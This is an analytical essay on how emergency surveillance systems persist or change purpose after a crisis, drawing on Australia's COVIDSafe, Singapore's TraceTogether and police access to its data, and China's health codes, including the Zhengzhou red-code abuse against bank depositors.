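# Mission creep in emergency AI deployments after the crisis ends

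## How emergency systems outlast emergencies

Mission creep is the growth of a programme beyond its original aim, including its continued use after the crisis that justified it. Emergencies make this more likely because officials bring in a system quickly, on the understanding that it is temporary, and the emergency then fades without an obvious day when somebody must switch the system off.

Australia and Singapore both used contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic. These apps record which phones have come close to one another, so that users can be warned if someone they met tests positive. Australia's app, COVIDSafe, stopped on 16 August 2022, and the government deleted all the data in its central store, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *End of the COVIDSafe data period*. Singapore's app, TraceTogether, gathered the same sort of data for the same purpose, but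 the police asked for some of it in a murder investigation. Tan (2021), a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in the speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the request produced nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Singapore has since shut down TraceTogether and deleted its data, except for the data from the murder case, which the police will hold indefinitely, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police made their request in the middle of the pandemic, and Singapore still shut the system down later, so a change of use and a failure to shut down are separate problems.

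### Persistence, new purposes and expansion

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one officials introduced it for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more strictly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. Under this definition, creep differs from ordinary innovation because people mistake a change of kind for a change of degree and do not hold the debate it calls for. The broader first definition works better for comparing cases, since it also covers a new use that a government announces openly and puts to a vote. Researchers can then check in each case whether anyone debated the change.

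The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, has published an opposing view, that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work. On this view, the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features, and the risk is present wherever somebody holds data. This may be too sweeping, because plenty of organisations hold data that nobody ever puts to a second use. It is still a good reason to look at what a system could do as well as what its owners said about it.

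An emergency system can outgrow its emergency in three ways, which discussions of creep often run together:

- It can persist, which means that it goes on running, or stands ready to run, after the emergency. Singapore kept registration details for TraceTogether so that it could restart the system quickly if a worrying new variant appeared, and deleted them only in the final closure.
- It can change purpose, as when police officers ask for health data.
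- It can expand, which means that it covers more people or gives officials more powers. During Singapore's debate on police access, several members of Parliament asked the government to allow it for more kinds of offence, and Tan refused.

An emergency system can change purpose without any decision that an outsider would notice. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) gives an example from disaster response, where human operators supervise swarms of drones. The control system estimates each operator's fatigue from physiological signals so that it can pass tasks to the drones when the operator is overloaded. This gives the employer a record of how each operator copes under strain, which it may start to use for evaluations, promotions or fitness checks. Operators in a hierarchical organisation would find it hard to object. Longo presents this change of use as a risk to guard against,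 not as something that has happened, though each step in it is ordinary.

Keeping a useful system is not in itself an abuse. A database that a health service buys in a panic may be better than what it had before, and it would be wasteful to scrap it just because it was bought in an emergency. There is also a case for using such systems for some new purposes. Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, argued in a statement to Parliament, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), that in very serious cases, such as murder or terrorism, it was not reasonable to deny the police access to a class of data.

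Keeping an emergency system after the crisis is hard to justify because people accepted it for a particular purpose. Singapore's government presented TraceTogether as a tool for tracing infections, and participation reached 78% of residents. Emergencies also let governments deploy systems without evidence that they work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a study of contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports in 34 countries, found that governments had rolled these tools out with no agreed way to show whether they worked. A government that wants to keep such a tool after the crisis should therefore give the public the justification it did not have to give at the start.

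### What has to end

An emergency system consists of a legal authority, the permissions that people and software hold, and a technical system with its data. It has ended only when all three have ended.

The legal authority is the statute, order or contract that allows the system to operate. In Australia, the health minister ended COVIDSafe's authority with a formal determination under section 94Y of the Privacy Act, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Additional legacy information on the COVIDSafe app* (2023). But other laws usually apply to a system besides the one written for it. Singapore's police made their request under section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, a general power to order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, rather than under a tracing law. Such a power applies to emergency data for as long as the data exist.

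Permissions let particular people and programs act under the authority, through means such as an official's login, a supplier's remote access, or the key that one database uses to draw records from another. Repealing a law does not cancel these permissions. Someone has to find and cancel each one, and nobody may have kept a list. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. Its permissions largely determine what it can do.

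Apps, servers, databases and copies of data can also outlast an emergency. In mid-2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the infrastructure behind pandemic apps, including identity-checking services and external data stores, was still in place in many countries and that governments could easily reinstate or repurpose it. Governments can use remaining infrastructure again under a new law or an existing general one after the emergency law ends, and if they still have the legal power, they can rebuild what was dismantled without seeking new authority.

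A standard remedy for emergency powers that outlast the emergency is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it, so the power lapses if nobody acts. Writers on pandemic apps often used the term more loosely. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) applies it to the promise most app authorities had made to delete the data once the pandemic was over, and adds that "end of the pandemic" is a vague term. Governments did later choose very different dates. Australia's minister ended COVIDSafe nine months before the World Health Organization declared, in May 2023, that Covid-19 was no longer an international emergency, and Singapore's government waited until eight months after. Neither country's closing provision was strictly a sunset clause, because each let a minister choose the date. DP-3T, a privacy-protecting design for tracing apps, came closer,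 because it automatically deletes data from both the server and the phones after a fixed period.

Purpose limitation is the rule that nobody may use data or powers obtained for one stated purpose for another. In practice such rules have exceptions, and their strength depends largely on who writes those exceptions. Smart Nation's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* explains that Singapore's amended law restricted personal tracing data to contact tracing, except for criminal investigations and proceedings in seven categories of serious offence. A written rule also relies on the restraint of everyone who has access, so Longo wants purpose limitation built into the architecture of crisis technologies from the start.

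Decommissioning a system means permanently taking it out of service, along with its access, data, copies and connections. Removing an app from the app stores is a small part of this. Copies are hard to delete even in a fairly simple system. In one design that the 2020 survey examined, an infected user uploads data to a server, which sends other phones the "seeds" they need to reconstruct the signals the user's phone had broadcast. If the user later withdraws consent, the server can delete its own copy at once, but it was unclear how anyone could immediately erase the seeds on other phones, where they stay until they expire after 21 days.

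Outsiders also need a way to confirm that data was deleted. *COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Mobile Apps* (2020), a guide for decision makers, says that developers' promises to delete data are insufficient and that users should be able to check for themselves. Australia used a regulator instead. Its privacy commissioner's office assessed the deletion of the COVIDSafe data and concluded that the Department of Health and Aged Care had met its obligations, according to the department's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023).

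### Predictions from the first year of the pandemic

Many people expected mission creep in pandemic surveillance, and *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance* (Comer, Donelle and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review that maps what they wrote. The team's first search, for English-language work on digital surveillance in this and earlier epidemics, returned 18,449 records. After removing duplicates, screening the rest and narrowing the subject to Covid-19, the team kept 147 peer-reviewed publications from the pandemic's first year and added 79 other items, mostly news reports and opinion pieces. Together, these works described digital surveillance in 90 countries and regions.

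Thirty of the 226 works raised function creep or mission creep, while 138 raised privacy and data security. Comer and colleagues describe the discussion of creep as "largely speculative in nature". Writers pointed to measures from earlier emergencies, such as the surveillance that the United States and other countries introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reasoned that the same could follow Covid-19. Speculation was reasonable in work from 2020, when the emergency was still going on and no system had had the chance to outlive it. But the number of works that raised the concern doesn't indicate how often creep occurs.

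The review also covers publications only up to 31 December 2020, five days before Balakrishnan explained to Parliament how the police could obtain TraceTogether data.

Later evidence partly supports some of the predictions, though it supports the general expectation of reuse better than the details. One author in the review warned that India's tracing app, Aarogya Setu, might be used to monitor and discriminate against certain groups for political ends. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that by 2023 India had transformed the app as part of a move to new health data and digital identity systems, which is a new purpose but not the one predicted. Other authors asked whether police forces might one day use tracing data against racial minorities. The Institute records police use of tracing data in Singapore and Germany, and the sale of app data to third parties in the United States, but its account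 of those incidents contains nothing about race.

A list of incidents cannot give a rate either, because it leaves out the systems that closed quietly. Testing the predictions requires cases that someone followed after the emergency ended. Six are documented well enough: China's health codes, TraceTogether, the tracing apps of Australia and Europe, the data work of the US company Palantir for Britain's National Health Service, the video analysis that France introduced for the 2024 Olympics, and Section 702, a US surveillance law. Six cases are too few to give a rate, and several are well documented because they caused controversy. They can show how a system stayed, changed or grew, and what, if anything, stopped it.

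Most pandemic apps were not AI. TraceTogether kept an encrypted log of nearby devices on the user's phone or on a small token, and erased the entries after 25 days. Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing app technology*, a review of 97 papers on the ethics of these apps, refer to them as AI systems, but a log of Bluetooth contacts makes no predictions or decisions. The apps are therefore decent evidence about authority, access and data that remain after the reason for them has gone, since AI agents depend on those too. They are much weaker evidence about systems that act, because an agent with leftover access might carry on working, while a forgotten contact log sits unused until somebody opens it.

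### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case. What did officials promise? Who could change the use? What ended the system? What remained?

A promise to end an emergency program is more useful if outsiders can tell when officials have broken it. Balakrishnan told Parliament that after the pandemic the government would "most happily and cheerfully stand the TT programme down". The government did so three years later, but his promise included no date and did not specify who would decide when the pandemic was over.

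The people who make a promise about a system may also not control how it is used. Singapore's government assured the public about the privacy of TraceTogether data when the police already had the power to demand them under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." It is therefore worth asking which bodies could get access to a system, legally or technically, including those that had no part in introducing it.

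Emergency systems end in ways such as an expiry date, a minister's decision, a court ruling or disuse. An expiry date takes effect even if everyone has lost interest. A minister has to care enough to end a system, usually after public attention has moved elsewhere. Disuse may leave the data and permissions in place.

Emergency systems can leave behind data, equipment, contracts and habits. Longo describes how organisations gradually reshape roles, procedures and training around what a system offers, so that early design choices shape the work for years. Sometimes there is a good reason to keep what remains. Singapore's police are keeping the TraceTogether data from the murder case because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence many years from now, and the police might then have to disclose the data.

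## China's health codes

China's health codes recorded contacts, and for almost three years the colour of the code on a person's phone also determined whether they could board a train, enter a shop or go to work. An official could misuse a health code just by changing its colour, whereas misusing a contact log requires getting hold of the data and then acting on them.

*COVID-19 and Health Code* (Liang, 2020) dates the first code to 9 February 2020, when the payment platform Alipay launched it in Hangzhou. The messaging platform WeChat followed immediately, and within about six months the codes covered at least 900 million users in more than 300 cities.

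### From a declaration to a closed door

People applied for a code in an app or in a mini-program, a small program that runs inside WeChat or Alipay. Shen and Wang (2023), in *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics*, describe a form on which applicants gave their name, identity or passport number, and phone number. Applicants also reported their travel over the past 14 days, any contact with confirmed or suspected patients, and symptoms such as fever or a dry cough. Some cities, including Beijing, also required facial recognition, according to Zhong (2022), in *China’s COVID Apps*.

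Local systems then checked the declaration against official data. Zhong writes that health authorities, public transport operators and customs supplied information for the colour, and that the three state-owned telecom companies supplied travel histories based on the base stations a phone had connected to. The national technical standards of April 2020 also allowed the use of test results, temperatures taken at checkpoints and data from phones that had stayed too long in a risky area, according to TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020). Each region could decide which of these to use, so a person's colour could depend on different evidence in different places.

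The province of Shaanxi published its rules for turning data into a colour in Shaanxi's COVID-19 leading group's *关于加强和改进陕西健康码应用的通知* (2020), a notice of 31 March 2020:

| Colour | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | People who had been abroad or in a high-risk area in the past 14 days; confirmed and suspected patients; symptomless carriers and close contacts under observation; patients discharged less than 14 days earlier; others who "need" high-risk management | Hospital treatment for patients, and generally 14 days of supervised isolation for the rest |
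| Yellow | People from medium-risk areas; people with fever, a dry cough or shortness of breath; recovered patients whose 14-day check was normal; others who "need" medium-risk management | 14 days of isolation at home, or a trip to a fever clinic for people with symptoms |
| Green | Everyone else | Freedom to travel and work, given a normal temperature |

A code's colour changed with its holder's data. In Shaanxi, a green code turned yellow if its holder's temperature rose above 37.3°C, and a close contact's red code turned green after an isolation period without symptoms.

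The last group in the red row matters for what happened later. Interim rules from Chongqing's COVID-19 leading group, *重庆市新冠肺炎疫情防控健康码管理与服务暂行办法* (2021), similarly gave a red code to anyone who needed isolating "for other reasons". Health officials could hardly list every kind of exposure in advance, so some discretion was sensible. But the provision meant that someone could get a red code without a positive test, a known contact or a journey to a risky place.

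Thousands of guards and shop assistants enforced the health codes at entrances, but had no way of checking the decisions behind them. Shaanxi required checks at airports, stations, workplaces, housing compounds, shops, libraries and hospitals. Staff there could scan a visitor's code with an administrator's version of the app to see the person's declaration, then take their temperature and report a fever. In Chongqing, people with a red code could not go out at all. Any shop, employer or housing compound that found a yellow code had to hold the person on the spot and notify the neighbourhood authorities.

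Many places also displayed venue codes, which visitors scanned with their phones to gain entry. These scans recorded where people had been, and in Zhengzhou they later triggered red codes.

The checks also affected people they were not meant to find. Shine's *QR codes, health passports* cites local media reports that a criminal who had been on the run for two decades surrendered because he could not enter a store or get work without a code. Officials did not need to give the code a policing purpose for this to happen, because shops and employers already required it.

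### Who could change a colour

Local governments ran the codes and usually built them with a developer. Sichuan's developer was the province's big data centre, and Guizhou's was a state-owned company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data. The planned national platform was more like a directory that provinces could use to look up each other's information. TechNode points out that the regions set the risk levels, decided how to use them and handled the complaints.

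This produced large local differences. Liang found that a yellow code meant seven days of quarantine in Hangzhou and 14 in Shandong province. Within seven weeks of the first code's launch, local officials in parts of Shaanxi were turning every green code yellow when its holder arrived from another province. The March 2020 notice ordered them to stop at once.

Software assigned most colours, but people had to be able to correct mistakes or add someone whom a health investigator had identified. Chongqing's rules named no official who had to approve such a change. The city's big data department ran the system day to day. It also helped handle appeals, along with staff from the health, police and telecom authorities and from the political-legal apparatus, the part of the Communist Party and state that oversees policing and the courts. Residents could complain through a hotline or in the app,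 but their complaints went to the bodies that supplied the data or ran the code.

From early on, some written rules limited what the data could be used for. Shaanxi's notice barred organisations from using it for anything except epidemic control, and Chongqing's rules contained a similar ban.

### The Zhengzhou red codes

On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, supposedly for system upgrades. They then stopped withdrawals at the counter too. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the banks said they were cooperating with a police investigation into a financial crime connected with a shareholder. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings and protest outside the banking regulator's office.

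In June their health codes turned red. Some had arrived with green codes, which changed after someone identified them as depositors with a grievance, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. One depositor told Sixth Tone that four relatives registered in the same household also went red on 14 June. Another, in Qingdao, had not left home, but her Zhengzhou code turned red when she scanned a venue code on 11 June, and her Qingdao code turned red a week later. The false colour may have spread from one city's system to the other's, though Sixth Tone does not explain the second change.

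After depositors complained online and to journalists, the discipline authorities in Zhengzhou opened an investigation and announced the result within a week. They counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned venue codes on site. The other 871 were elsewhere and, according to Shen and Wang, had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that other people sent them. The officials had arranged for a listed depositor's code to turn red when the depositor scanned a Zhengzhou venue code, and the system evidently did not check whether the person was in the city.

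China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the five people responsible. Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's political-legal commission, also headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre. He and the deputy head, Zhang Linlin, made the decision and asked three others to carry it out: Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, who were responsible for social stability and health code management, and Yang Yaohuan, deputy manager of a city big data company.

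The authorities called it a typical abuse of power. They dismissed Feng from all Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning within the Party and a demotion, Chen a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang a demerit each. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that the penalties were internal Party discipline and that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The authorities did not explain in the announcement how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists.

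The investigators found that the five had broken Henan's regulations on managing health codes and changing their colours, but the province had no check by anyone outside their chain of command. Feng and Zhang could give instructions to the people who operated the code. The outcome suggests that nobody from a health authority had to confirm a medical reason before a code turned red, since it would have been much harder to give red codes to 1,317 bank customers if each one had needed a matching test result or contact record. The depositors also had no quick, independent way to challenge a colour. In Zhengzhou, their codes turned green again only after intensive media coverage.

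The political scientist Patricia Thornton treats the case as overreach by local bodies that the zero-Covid policy had unexpectedly empowered. This reading fits the evidence about who gave the order, and it suggests that a stronger instruction from Beijing would not have been enough, since similar local officials would have had to carry it out. The central government repeated its ban on using codes for non-epidemic purposes within days, according to China Daily's *Abuse of epidemic controls criticized* (2022). It also issued "nine prohibitions" against misuse, but these remained policy guidance rather than statute, according to Liu and Ma's *A study of Chinese law on restricting personal liberty for public health* (2025).

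In early July some codes turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) cites nine depositors from different provinces who described this and said they had not left their cities. One of them, Jia Mei, found her code red at 6 a.m. on 8 July. She rang the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later and the code turned green within minutes, without explanation. The city's big data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an overnight upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

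The timing of Jia's call fits the city's account. But one depositor said around 400 of them were planning to go to Zhengzhou that day, and an upgrade fault doesn't obviously explain why so many of the people reporting red codes were depositors in the same four banks. It is therefore reasonable to suspect deliberate misuse in July, but it is unproven, unlike the misuse in June, which the authorities confirmed.

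### What closed after zero-Covid

In 2021, before both incidents, the State Council, China's cabinet, instructed that nobody should use personal information collected for disease control for other purposes. After the pandemic, officials were to destroy the health codes or see that they were "properly handled", according to South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. Chongqing adopted almost the same formula for its data that November. The instruction, as reported, set no deadline, and the option of proper handling weakens the option of destruction a good deal, because a local government can merge a code into another service and call that proper handling.

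China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is stricter. It requires anyone who processes personal data to delete it once it has served its purpose. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that authorities no longer had a legitimate legal basis for keeping pandemic health-code data. She said they could continue to use it if individuals gave separate consent or if it was completely anonymous. Zhang thought the real problem was local non-compliance, because the law's enforcement provision "lacks real teeth".

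The national travel card, a separate app that used phone signals to show whether somebody had been in a high-risk area, was the first system to close. It went offline at the end of 12 December 2022, days after the government had dropped most zero-Covid restrictions, and the operators erased its data. The BBC's *China deactivates national Covid tracking app* noted that this made little difference to daily life, because cities and provinces still had their own apps. The card was the easiest system to end because it had one narrow function and a single national version.

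Guangdong followed in February 2023, shutting down several services within its health code app, such as health declarations and the portals for elderly people and young children, and deleting their data. Caixin's editorial *Disable China's 'Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023) pointed out that month that the code itself was still in operation. The South China Morning Post described a broader deletion, reporting that Guangdong was the first province to announce that it would delete all Covid-related data from its app, and that it finished two days later.

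Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, went further a few weeks later. Its big data centre deleted one billion pieces of personal information, mostly from testing people and tracking their movements, and closed 40 apps, including a code that recorded visits to public venues. Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data* adds that the city banned further storage or transfer of Covid-19 data and promised measures to prevent anyone from restoring the deleted records. Of the local closures, Wuxi's came closest to decommissioning because it covered software, data and future copies.

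Other places built on their existing systems. Shanghai's big data centre said in December 2022 that it had no plans to retire the local code, because its uses were "not limited to pandemic prevention and control". Beijing and Guizhou merged their codes into general government service platforms, though Beijing promised the "timely removal" of data on disease control. A person close to one provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that the pandemic data were more comprehensive than earlier records and would probably go into a police database. This is one anonymous source's prediction, so it is weak evidence that any police force received the data.

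The most systematic study of what remained of the health codes is Jiang and Zheng (2023), *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*. In August 2023, eight months after the end of zero-Covid, Jiang and Zheng could still open the health code apps of all 31 provincial regions of mainland China. These included Jiangsu's, so people in Wuxi still had a provincial code after their city had closed its own. Jiang and Zheng scored 30 of the apps' privacy policies for compliance with the law. Twenty-two policies promised to delete or anonymise personal information after a retention period, but only two said that third parties would be told to delete it or stop processing it, so the plans for deletion largely left out copies held by contractors and partner organisations. The study assessed only the written policies, and actual deletion may have been better or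 worse.

### Reports of a return in December 2023

During a wave of respiratory illness in late 2023, social media users in several provinces posted screenshots of green health codes and wrote that the system was back. On 1 December, the Chinese outlet Top News published an investigation of these claims, but the article then disappeared from its website. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete news report probing return of COVID tracking* (2023) attributes the removal to censors. It also quotes a nurse in Wuhan who said that parts of Fujian, Guangdong, Shaanxi and Sichuan had resumed using codes, and a resident of Chengdu, in Sichuan, who doubted that the codes were back.

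Officials in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, told Top News that some parts of the app had never closed. They said they had switched off its power to restrict travel in February 2023 and had not reactivated it. This agrees with what Caixin and Jiang and Zheng had found earlier in the year, and an app that was still running would be expected to show a green code. The reports establish that the apps still existed and could display a code, but not that anybody used a code's colour to restrict people's movement. The deletion of the article is not evidence that somebody did.

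### The argument over keeping the codes

Local governments were planning permanent uses within four months of the first code. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed a colour-graded code that would use medical records, check-ups and lifestyle data to rank people by a personal health index. The proposal caused controversy, according to Pearl River Times (2020), which also reported that Guangzhou intended its code to serve as a long-term electronic identity and that Shanghai wanted to turn its own into a general service code. TechNode reported that the national standards of April 2020 had already mentioned a "long-term" perspective and a possible "medical history code".

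Officials argued that the codes worked, were popular and could make other services more convenient. The National Health Commission's *Health QR code facilitates China's epidemic prevention and control* (2020) cites a survey in which over 90% of respondents hoped the code would play a more important role after the pandemic. Shen and Wang cite an academic survey of users in Wuhan and Hangzhou that found less enthusiasm. Almost four in ten supported extensive use of the apps, though very few wanted to restrict or abolish them.

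Shen and Wang themselves favour keeping the system under a national law, and they make the practical case more fully than the officials did:

- Local governments have spent a great deal on the codes and would have to pay again in another pandemic.
- Some provinces embedded the code in a wider government app, where deleting its data could disrupt other services.
- Several places have already converted their codes. Hainan's, for instance, gives access to city buses in Haikou and connects users to duty-free shops.

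The cost argument seems weak. More than 200 Chinese cities had health codes by March 2020, about a month after the first one appeared, so a government that needed them again could probably rebuild them quickly. The difficulty of deleting embedded data is a more serious point, but it results from how some provinces designed their apps, and it would be odd for a design choice to determine whether the public's data should be kept.

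Against this, Zhao Hong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that health apps lost their legitimacy when emergency management ended. Zhao wanted the data deleted completely, since removing identifying details would not fully remove the risk of exposure, and said that operators should ask permission again for any other use. Leaks were also a practical worry, and Shen and Wang mention the online sale of celebrities' photos and identity details from Beijing's health code system.

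Liu, in *健康码非常态非常用底线不可突破*, similarly argued that governments should retire the code in an orderly way once they had the epidemic under control, because it had begun as a temporary measure against a poorly understood virus. Huang, Gu and Lu (2022), in *健康码的常态化治理*, would allow continued use if it was legitimate and necessary and balanced public power with private rights.

Zheng Lei, a professor at Fudan University, proposed the most detailed exit plan as zero-Covid ended, in an interview for Jin's *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code* (2022). Zheng said governments should destroy, seal or anonymize test results and venue records, which had not existed before the pandemic. Other information, such as travel records, should again be available only to the agencies that already held it, with no further sharing through the code. "The medical authorities do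 not need to know people's travel information," Zheng said. Under the plan, people could still choose to use a code to register at a hospital or enter a library.

Zheng's plan addresses the connections between databases, which gave health codes much of their power. A government could delete every record a code had created and still leave those connections open. Shen and Wang's proposed law addresses the power to change a code's colour, and neither proposal would be sufficient without the other. Their law would make the rules for changing codes public, punish arbitrary changes and give people a way to seek redress.

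### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In November 2022, a month before the end of zero-Covid, the National Health Commission and two other state bodies published a plan for a unified health information platform. Caixin's *China to Expand Digital Health Code Use for Unified National Platform* (2022) reported that each resident was to have a digital health record and a "full-featured electronic health code" by 2025. RNZ's *China's planned national digital health code system raises concerns over state surveillance* reported that a social media hashtag about living with digital health codes after Covid drew more than 38 million views. Electronic codes for medical records and appointments existed before the pandemic, and they differ from the colour codes that controlled entry to places. But the plan also called for linking health information to national identity numbers and sharing data between health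 bodies and other institutions, according to an analysis in Asia Times. These are the sort of connections Zheng wanted to undo.

It is unclear whether provinces could still bring back the colours. Guangzhou's statement that it had switched off travel restrictions dates from December 2023 and covers only that city, and the apps that Jiang and Zheng opened in August 2023 may have changed since.

The law has changed more visibly. China's legislature revised the general Emergency Response Law in June 2024 and the Infectious Diseases Law in April 2025, then adopted a new law on public health emergencies in September 2025. Chongqing had cited earlier versions of the first two laws as a basis for its health code. The new law sets up a national reporting system that requires hospitals to report actual or potential emergencies within two hours, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance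 public health emergency response capacity* (2025).

The revised Infectious Diseases Law took effect on 1 September 2025. Caixin's *China Revises Infectious Disease Law to Better Protect Individual Rights* (2025) describes it as an attempt to strengthen both public health defences and individual rights. NPC Observer's *COVID-19 and China's Newly Revised Infectious Diseases Law* (2025) notes that the law limits the use of the most severe restrictions. The law also expands the authority of local governments, which ran the health codes, and penalises people who do not comply with epidemic controls. In October 2025, Liu and Ma still saw a need for stronger procedural guarantees, judicial oversight and regulation of digital surveillance tools.

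## Singapore's TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's police asked for TraceTogether data in a murder case, even though the minister in charge of the app had told the public that the data were only for contact tracing. A general police power already covered the request, so the police broke no rules, unlike the Zhengzhou officials, who violated provincial rules when they turned depositors' health codes red.

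### How the records reached the government

TraceTogether estimated the distance to other users' phones from the strength of their Bluetooth signals, according to *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia*. Each phone kept a 25-day list of encounters that did not include their locations.

The list left the phone only if its owner tested positive for Covid-19. The government then sent the owner a PIN, and entering the PIN uploaded the list to the Ministry of Health, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Factsheet* (2020) explains that the token some people carried instead of the app had no internet connection, so contact tracers could read it only if an infected user handed it over. A separate system, SafeEntry, logged people's visits to malls and other premises and stored the records on a government server.

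This design kept the government from building a central record of everyone's contacts. It gave much less protection against the police, who could order a person involved in an investigation to hand over the phone or token. By June 2020 the app also registered each user's national identity number, which helped contact tracers quickly work out who had met whom and would presumably have helped detectives do the same.

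### Seven months between the promise and the disclosure

On 5 June 2020, Balakrishnan assured Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme* (2020): "This data is only used for contact tracing." The police had apparently already asked for some of it, since the murder happened in May and Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*, dates the request to the same month.

Balakrishnan later gave Parliament his account of what followed. In late October 2020, a member of the public asked him whether he was certain that the police would not use the data in murder cases. He had his staff check, and they told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied and that the police had already made one request. He then discussed with Cabinet colleagues several times whether to exempt the data.

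In early December 2020, Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, filed a question about the use of TraceTogether data. Tan answered on 4 January 2021 that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021).

The app's privacy statement had made the same promise as the minister. It was changed on the day of Tan's answer to mention the Criminal Procedure Code, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Privacy in Singapore*. Two days later officials revised the factsheet from June 2020. The online version carries its original date, with a note about the update at the bottom, so it is not a reliable record of what people read when they signed up. On 8 January, in the ministry's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021),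 the government acknowledged its error and promised a law.

Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, pointed out in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* that in November the pandemic task force had tied the next easing of restrictions to a sign-up rate of at least 70%. He said the rate was around 50% in early December and reportedly reached 70% on 21 December. About a fifth of the population therefore joined within two weeks, when the minister already knew his assurance was wrong.

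Singh told Parliament that some Singaporeans suspected the government of withholding the information until it had met its target. The timing does not prove this, since a slow Cabinet discussion would have produced the same dates. But the government could have corrected the assurance in November without first deciding whether to change the law.

### Why the police needed no new power

Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code allows any police officer of sergeant rank or above to demand data by written order. The officer only has to consider the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation, according to LawPlayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 20*. The order does not require a judge's approval, and anyone who fails to comply commits an offence. The section also applies despite any other law on access to data, so a minister's promise or an app's privacy statement could not override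 it.

Balakrishnan compared TraceTogether data to phone and banking records, which the police could also demand. The comparison was slightly generous to the government, because an order for a bank customer's information had to come from an inspector, while a sergeant could order someone to hand over a TraceTogether token. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said on 5 January that the police would in practice use the data only for very serious offences. He conceded that this limit was "not in the legislation", Malay Mail reported.

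Balakrishnan later said that there would have been no debate if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his promise in June. The phrase would have made the promise accurate, but few users would have understood from it that a sergeant could ask for their token. Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, argued that the government could have avoided the controversy by making clear from the start that the police would use their powers.

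### What the February 2021 law allowed

The government introduced a bill on 1 February 2021 as an urgent measure. Parliament passed it the next day, and it took effect on 1 March. The Bill let the police obtain personal contact tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of corrosive or explosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism offences under three named statutes
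- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, if there is reason to believe that the escapee will cause imminent harm to others
- kidnapping, abduction or hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

The police could not demand, search for or seize the data to investigate any other offence, and anyone ordered to hand them over could lawfully refuse. Other public bodies could use the data only for contact tracing. An official or contractor who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The government needed Parliament's approval to add categories of offence and could not do so by ministerial order.

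The Bill applied despite any other written law and specifically named the Criminal Procedure Code. The June 2020 promise had no such override. A purpose limit restricts a general police power only if it has the force of law and expressly overrides that power.

The law did not cover anonymised data, or visitor logs that private businesses kept for themselves. Tan said that only an inspector or a more senior officer could make requests and that the Criminal Investigation Department would approve each one, but the Bill contained neither rule. He also acknowledged that if a court tried a serious and a minor offence together, it would not be feasible to separate the data used to investigate them.

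Joseph Cannataci, the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy, cited TraceTogether as an example of "surveillance creep". Singapore's ambassador rejected both that description and the term "function creep" in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021), arguing that the legislative amendments had restricted an existing police power.

The ambassador was right that the new law left the police with less access than they had before, but it did not end that access. Officials had introduced TraceTogether only for contact tracing, so the police request was function creep even though it was lawful.

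The opposition Workers' Party supported the Bill for much the same reason. Singh would have preferred to keep the original promise, but he thought Singaporeans had more privacy with the Bill than without it. The Progress Singapore Party opposed it. When members pointed out that Australia had banned police use of its app's data more strictly, Tan replied that every country was different and that Singapore's choices had kept it safe.

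### Lives at stake, and the cost in trust

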